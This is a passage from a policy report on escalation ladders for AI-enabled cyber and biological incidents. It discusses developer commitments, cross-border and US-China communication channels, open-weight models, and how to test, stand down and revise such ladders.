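This means *q* must be above 40%. If each developer gives the other a 30% chance of acting, neither acts. If they have read each other's plans and put the chance at 80%, both do. Nobody needs to threaten them, because each wants to restrict as long as the other does.

Now suppose that a developer that stays open while its rival restricts wins $40 million of business from the rival. Staying open is worth 40*q*, which is always more than 50*q* − 20, because *q* can't exceed 1. Each developer would do better to break its promise even if it were certain the other would keep to the plan. A fine of more than $10 million would make keeping the promise the better choice, provided each expected the other to comply.

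Publishing plans can solve a problem of trust, but it can't stop a company from profiting by breaking its word. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is evidence of the second problem. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it didn't act when its own trigger was met, and better access to government contracts for companies with good plans. These would help, but they need an authority that can judge whether the trigger has been met.

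Mengesha also admits that companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that the authority might mistake a full registry for real readiness. Similarly, many countries responded late to Ebola and COVID-19 even though they had committed to international health rules years earlier.

Advance commitment is still worth having, because it takes little effort and works well for actions that nobody profits from avoiding. A developer loses little by saving its records or warning a hospital. The parties could commit to those actions first, then add penalties for failing to take actions that cost a developer money, such as suspending a popular service.

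### When an incident crosses a border

Most frontier developers are in a few countries, but their users and victims can be anywhere. A developer should warn a foreign victim directly and call its own duty desk at the same time, and the desk should then call its counterpart in the victim's country.

| Incident | First calls | Next call | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American model breaks into an Australian agency | Developer to the agency and to the US desk | US desk to Australian desk | The developer has no working contact at the agency |
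| A user whom an American developer has banned orders dangerous DNA from a German company | DNA company to German police | German police to US police, who ask the developer | Privacy rules delay the user's records |
| Attackers use a model that runs on a Chinese company's servers against an American hospital | Hospital to CISA | US officials to Chinese officials | Nobody has agreed who answers or how quickly |
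| Someone may have released a pathogen | Hospital to the national health agency | Health agency to WHO | The government delays because it fears travel bans |

Countries without a large AI developer are in the weakest position. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, points out that Australia's crisis arrangements have no category for AI. If a chatbot coached someone to make a biological weapon and officials used the category for cyber incidents, they might bring in the wrong people. Grundy and Sadler want Australia to decide in advance who can authorise what and to have a practical line of communication with the United States, and the Medicare breach supports their case.

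Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends that governments prepare ready-to-use agreements before a crisis. Governments would settle the main obligations early and leave other parts adaptable to the type of crisis. Crossing a "red line", a level of risk that they all consider unacceptable, would activate particular parts. For example, evidence that someone was using AI to design a biological weapon could trigger a duty to share threat reports. Chatham House also wants national emergency powers with preset triggers and court oversight, and suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes host rapid-response teams.

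Its main example is a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had existed for years, so governments could adopt it fairly quickly once they agreed politically. This is good evidence that drafts save time when governments are writing new rules after a crisis, but weaker evidence that they would help during an attack, when officials have only hours to act. To help then, the modules need to list phone numbers, named officers and actions that don't require another vote.

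Britain plans to seek wider agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Britain will propose a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a promising place for the compact because the United States and China are both members, but the group works by consensus and will probably produce only broad principles. Britain could get something more practical by attaching a list of national duty desks and a common form for first reports, which countries could adopt without accepting anyone's authority over their companies.

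### The line between Washington and Beijing

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House confirmed the agreement. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

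Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the channel to let each side send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two sides have agreed to set it up, but neither has publicly promised to act on a warning.

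Crisis hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow set up theirs after the Cuban missile crisis and kept it for decades. But China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and a hotline is of little use if one side refuses calls to show anger.

The two governments could make the channel more reliable by starting with cases that embarrass neither of them. For example, if criminals in a third country were using models from both countries to attack hospitals, both governments would want to stop them. The duty could be as small as acknowledging a message within an hour and naming a technical contact. Warnings about state-sponsored hacking would be much harder, because the accused government would probably deny involvement and might learn how the other had detected the hacking.

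Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the China-US talks on AI turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system. That would be a sensible second step, particularly for models that nobody can withdraw after release.

### Models that nobody can recall

Much of the ladder depends on the developer being able to watch its users, suspend accounts and change its filters. None of this works for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer doesn't see the conversations, so it can't notice an attack at level 1 or ban anyone at level 2. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

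A stricter agreement doesn't solve this. A level 4 order to withdraw the model would stop new downloads from official sites and might prevent some later misuse, but a serious attacker would probably have a copy already.

Attackers may also switch to an open-weight model when a developer bans them. Once an open model is good enough for the attack, this limits what the ladder can achieve with closed models too. Anthropic estimated that other companies would match its Mythos model within 6 to 12 months, which gives a rough idea of how long control over a new capability might last. Defenders could use that time to patch software and improve DNA screening.

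The decision to release is the last reliable point of control for open-weight models. A ladder could require the developer to test for agreed dangerous capabilities before release, and to keep the weights private if the model crosses a threshold. This would delay the model's benefits to researchers and defenders, so the threshold should be high. A mistaken delay is still better than a mistaken release, because the developer can't recall the weights once they are public.

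After release, other parties have to do most of the work:

- **Sites that host models** can remove the weights and warn people who have downloaded them.
- **Cloud providers** can stop customers from running a known dangerous version, if they can detect it without reading everyone's data.
- **DNA synthesis companies** can still hold a suspicious order, whichever model the customer used.
- **Hospitals, water companies and other likely targets** can patch the weaknesses that the model is good at finding.

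Cloud providers and hosting sites should also sign the ladder, because an agreement between only a government and the leading closed developers would leave out the companies best placed to act when someone misuses an open model.

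## Testing the ladder, standing down and revising it

An untested escalation ladder will probably fail at some ordinary point, such as a phone number that no longer works or an approval nobody knows how to get. CISA, the US cyber agency, had this kind of trouble with its own plans in May 2026.

### CISA's missing playbook

A CISA contractor copied passwords and administrator keys for some of the agency's cloud servers to a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they stayed for almost six months. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian emailed the contractor and tried a CISA form meant for reporting flaws in other organisations' products, then turned to the journalist Brian Krebs, who alerted the agency on 15 May.

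CISA had a general incident playbook when it responded to its own data breach, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), but it had none for GitHub and cloud services, so staff had to write one early in the response. CISA admitted this in a statement that Security Management's *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from Own Data Breach* dates to 9 July and HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident* reprints. The Next Web's *The US agency that defends federal networks did not have its own* overstated the admission when it reported in July that CISA had no prepared plan for handling a cybersecurity incident.

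The incident is a useful warning, although it had nothing to do with AI. CISA had specialist staff and a plan, but the plan didn't cover a fairly predictable kind of accident. Staff would probably have found the gap if they had spent an afternoon talking through a leak of cloud keys.

CISA called its response "swift" in its statement but did not say how long the missing playbook delayed it. KrebsOnSecurity found that the agency took more than 48 hours to cancel the cloud keys and many other important secrets. CISA blamed the delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections to partners. Its records showed that nobody had used the leaked credentials outside its own systems.

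After hackers got into another federal agency through a flaw it hadn't patched, CISA found that the agency's outdated, untested response plan had delayed help from outside specialists, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*.

### Four kinds of test

The frequencies in this table are suggestions.

| Test | What happens | What it can find | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
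| Contact check | Someone calls each number on the list without warning, including at night | Dead numbers, people who can't authorise anything | Monthly |
| Tabletop exercise | Decision-makers talk through a scenario | Unclear roles, missing legal powers | Twice a year |
| Timed drill | Staff carry out the steps on test accounts and practice systems | Slow approvals, tools that don't work | Every three months |
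| Replay | Duty officers classify a past incident after someone has changed some of the facts | Triggers that are too strict or too loose | Before the ladder starts and after each revision |

Tabletop exercises are the least demanding way to involve senior people, but they don't show how long a step takes in practice. An executive can say "we would suspend the account" in five seconds. Only a drill would reveal that the one engineer with permission to suspend accounts can't be reached at night.

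FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), a commentary by Kathy Hsu, describes a typical failure. A security team detects stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account, and the notice sent to a federal partner lacks the technical evidence the partner needs to act. Hsu wants partners to agree beforehand on what counts as success, since one team may count an alert as success while another expects containment.

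Under its new cyber strategy, the FBI aims to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. A drill should therefore also measure how long the recipient takes to act on the warning.

Replays of famous incidents need changed facts because everyone knows how the incidents ended. In a replay of the Medicare breach, the agent could still be connected and copying patient records. In a replay of GTG-1002, the attackers could switch to an open-weight model after the first ban. Someone who didn't write the triggers should choose the changes. That person should also mix in plenty of harmless reports, which the ten-incident trial by Gomez and colleagues lacked.

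### Exercises so far

CISA ran the US government's first AI incident exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. More than 50 specialists spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through a cyber incident that involved an AI-enabled system. CISA named OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir, the FBI and the National Security Agency among the participants.

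Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the second exercise later that year. The exercise tested a draft of CISA's AI playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 specialists took part across the two exercises.

The lessons that CISA and the participants made public are general. An attack on an AI-enabled system needs a different playbook from the usual hack, participants said, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). FedScoop's *CISA leads its first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reported that Clayton Romans, a CISA official, wanted new and experienced companies to come away with a shared vocabulary. The exercises produced a playbook, but CISA doesn't appear to have published any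 response times or error rates. The exercises concentrated on attacks against AI systems rather than attacks that use them.

Later exercises came closer to AI-enabled attacks:

- **US Army, April 2026.** Fourteen technology executives spent half a day at the Pentagon on a scenario in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes the aim as faster adoption of AI tools for defence. The head of Army Cyber Command took away 19 points for improvement, which the Army didn't list.
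- **Members of Congress, July 2026.** Representatives weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*.
- **Cyber Shield 2026.** The New Hampshire National Guard confirms that this military exercise included AI, though an official declined to give DefenseScoop (2026) any details. Each team was due to receive its own report on strengths and weaknesses within 30 days.
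- **Cyber Storm X, autumn 2026.** CISA planned its largest exercise for 2,000 participants, with AI risks among the threats. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* includes a past participant's claim that the exercise improved a state agency's readiness "tenfold", without a measurement behind it.

Research organisations ran the best-known biological exercises. In February 2025, NTI and the Munich Security Conference gave senior leaders a scenario in which extremists used AI to engineer a virus that killed 60 million people. NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* concludes that such misuse is a plausible near-term risk. This is the participants' and organisers' judgement, since a scenario can't show that its events are likely.

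ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026) summarises RAND's findings from a simulated National Security Council response to an AI-enabled biological crisis. Participants consistently prioritised medical countermeasures, threat detection and partnerships with companies. They thought containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, which is a reason to practise the later levels of the biological ladder as well as the early ones.

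Of these exercises, Cyber Shield came closest to measuring performance, in its team reports, but those don't seem to be public. Exercises are still worth running without published scores, because participants meet the colleagues they will need in a crisis. But outsiders can't tell from a list of participants whether the response got any faster.

### Measuring whether it works

Suppose a duty desk tests level 2 (joint assessment) of the illustrative cyber ladder. All the results below are invented.

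| Measure | Test | Result | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first signal to classification | 20 unannounced drills | 15 finish within 30 minutes | 18 |
| Contacts reached | 60 calls at random hours | 54 people answer within 30 minutes | 57 |
| Agreement between classifiers | Two officers separately classify 50 cases | They agree on 42 | 44 |
| Missed escalations | 20 serious cases among 300 harmless ones | The desk misses 2 | At most 1 |
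| False escalations | The same 300 harmless cases | The desk escalates 9 | At most 3 |

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude could get into a target about an hour after first examining it. If classifying the incident takes 30 minutes, about 30 minutes remain to warn the target. The illustrative ladder allows four hours at level 2, so a developer could meet the deadline and still be too late for the fastest attacks. The deadline should be counted from the first automatic alert, not from when a reviewer opens it.

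**Contacts.** A level 2 response may need four people, one each at the developer, the cloud provider, the agency and the organisation under attack. If each meets the target of answering 95% of the time, all four answer only 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With an equally reliable backup for each person, the figure rises to 99%, provided that whatever makes someone unreachable doesn't also affect their backup. Most of the test calls should come outside office hours, because office hours make up only 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

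**Agreement.** The officers agree on whether to escalate 84% of the cases, but some of that is luck. If each escalates 28% of cases, two people guessing at those rates would agree about 60% of the time (0.28² + 0.72²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this problem, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve:

(0.84 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.60

The target of 44 cases corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7. The cases the officers disagree on are the most useful result, because they show which triggers need clearer wording.

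**Errors.** If the desk receives 200 early notices a week, almost all harmless, even a 3% rate of false escalations would start about six needless joint assessments a week. At the earlier invented cost of $200,000 each, that is $1.2 million a week. Meeting the 1% target would cut the number of needless assessments to about two a week.

The desk must report missed and false escalations together, since it could eliminate false ones by never escalating anything. An outside panel should decide the right answers before the test. A desk that catches all 20 serious cases could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The parties would need to add new cases every year to measure that rate more precisely.

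### Deciding when to stand down

The parties need to agree on what evidence would justify lowering a level before anyone raises it. The waiting periods below are rough guesses, apart from the rule for an infectious disease.

| Level | Evidence for standing down | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber containment | The victim has removed the attacker's access, and nobody has seen the attacker return for seven days | Developer and agency, after the victim confirms |
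| Cyber restriction | The attack method no longer works on the model, or operators have patched the systems at risk | Developer and agency |
| Cyber emergency | Essential services have run normally for 72 hours | Whoever leads the national response |
| Biological containment | Police have accounted for the dangerous material | Police, with advice from the health agency |
| Biological emergency | No new infections for twice the longest incubation period | Health agency |

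WHO normally waits 42 days after the last possible exposure to a confirmed Ebola case before declaring an outbreak over, which is twice the longest time symptoms usually take to appear. A toxin doesn't spread from person to person, so the health agency could stand down once it had found everyone exposed and removed the source.

Developers should lift restrictions in steps and watch for the attack to resume. They could restore a suspended feature to a small share of ordinary users, then to everyone after a quiet day or two. After the GitHub leak, CISA similarly waited to bring its development systems back until it had changed every credential in the environments the contractor had administered and put limits on uploads to public sites.

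Standing down also means withdrawing warnings. If police clear a researcher, the developer should restore the account, and every DNA company that received the researcher's name should hear that the concern was mistaken. Otherwise, these companies could refuse an innocent person's orders for years.

### Why levels stay raised

An official who lowers a level just before an attack will probably take the blame, whereas the burden of keeping it up for no good reason is spread over many other people, and nobody in particular is at fault. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the United States used from 2002 to 2011 show how this can keep levels high.

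The Homeland Security Advisory System had five levels: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. They were supposed to reflect how likely an attack was and how serious it could be, and to trigger specific actions by federal, state and local agencies, according to the Columbus, Georgia Office of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System*. The national level started at yellow and never fell below it. In August 2006 the government raised the level for flights after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners. An archived copy of DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* shows that the level for airlines was still orange on 2 November 2010.

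OODA Loop noted that when the color-coded threat level rose, local officials complained that the threat information was too vague and left police scrambling to work out which security measures to take. Schneier on Security's *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* argued that an alert that frightens people without giving them anything to do is ineffective and even helps terrorists.

In 2009 a 17-member task force of politicians, police executives and security experts found indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst, according to a passage reproduced in Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow*. The group was split over whether to keep the colours, but it wanted to cut the levels to three and make blue the normal one. It also found that the system had no dedicated staff in a crisis. After seven years, the system still lacked the basic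 parts of a ladder, including criteria for changing the threat status and a protocol for applying them to new information, according to the task force's list, which Security Debrief quotes.

The National Terrorism Advisory System, which replaced the colour-coded alerts in April 2011, had no permanent level. The government would issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat and an "imminent" alert if the threat was also specific and impending. Each alert would expire on a set date unless officials extended it.

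This fixed the main problem, but the bar was so high that the department issued no alerts in more than four years. Officials still warned people in other ways. *National Terrorism Threat Level* (Zuckerman, 2012) describes warnings that the FBI and the department sent to religious organisations and other groups during unrest in Egypt and Libya. In December 2015 the department added a lower step, the bulletin, for general trends. It then issued one bulletin after another for much of the next eight years, often about broadly similar threats.

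An expiry date helps, but officials can renew an alert out of habit. An AI ladder should give each incident its own level rather than set a national AI threat level, which could stay raised for too long. Every renewal should require new written evidence, and after a second renewal, someone who didn't make the original decision should review the alert. Drills should also include standing down, which participants never practise if they stop once the attack is under control.

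### What to revise, and when

The parties should review the ladder after every incident that reaches level 2 and after every major model release. A release is major if the model crosses an agreed capability threshold or makes attacks noticeably faster.

| Part | Question after an incident | Question after a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Did any fire late, wrongly or not at all? | Can the model do something dangerous that no trigger covers? |
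| Time limits | Which ones did the parties miss? | Can attackers now finish before the limit? |
| Contacts | Who didn't answer? | Who can restrict the new model at night? |
| Restrictions | Which are still in force, and why? | Can the developer restrict one feature without shutting down the whole model? |
| Defenders' access | Who lost a tool they needed? | Does their access carry over to the new model? |

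Banks had to respond quickly to Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. US regulators paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks so that the banks could strengthen their systems (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, 2026). The pause freed the banks' security staff, but regulators learned less about the banks at a risky time. In Britain, an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared the sector "prepared" after a single meeting (Bloomberg, *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says*, 2026). The group may have been right, but the meeting did not test the sector's preparedness.

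Developers release models every few months, so a full exercise after each release would be too much work. The parties could instead spend half a day replaying two or three incidents with the new model's abilities, preferably before the release. Each incident review should start automatically at stand-down and finish within 30 days, so that officials can't skip it as they did after the Exchange attacks.

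Every weakness found in a test needs a named person to fix it. The test should then be repeated because, as Hsu points out, closing a repair ticket shows only that someone completed the work. The ladder should also have a fixed annual review in case nothing else prompts one. CISA promised in January 2025 to update its AI playbook regularly, but no revision seems to have followed.

It isn't obvious who in the US government should run all this. CISA has the most experience of AI incident exercises with companies, but Geller (2026) reported in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that it has no visible role in the task force. Cuts, furloughs and layoffs have also affected about a third of its workforce since January 2025. If it had the money, CISA could still run the cyber drills, with NIST's AI testing centre advising on new models. The health department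 could run the biological drills, but none of the three should grade its own performance.

The developer, the agencies and a small group of cleared outside reviewers should see the full findings. Victims should see all the findings about their own systems, and other developers should learn of weaknesses their own systems might have too. The public needs much less detail, but should get a yearly report of how many incidents reached each level, which deadlines the parties missed, how long restrictions lasted and which faults remain unfixed.
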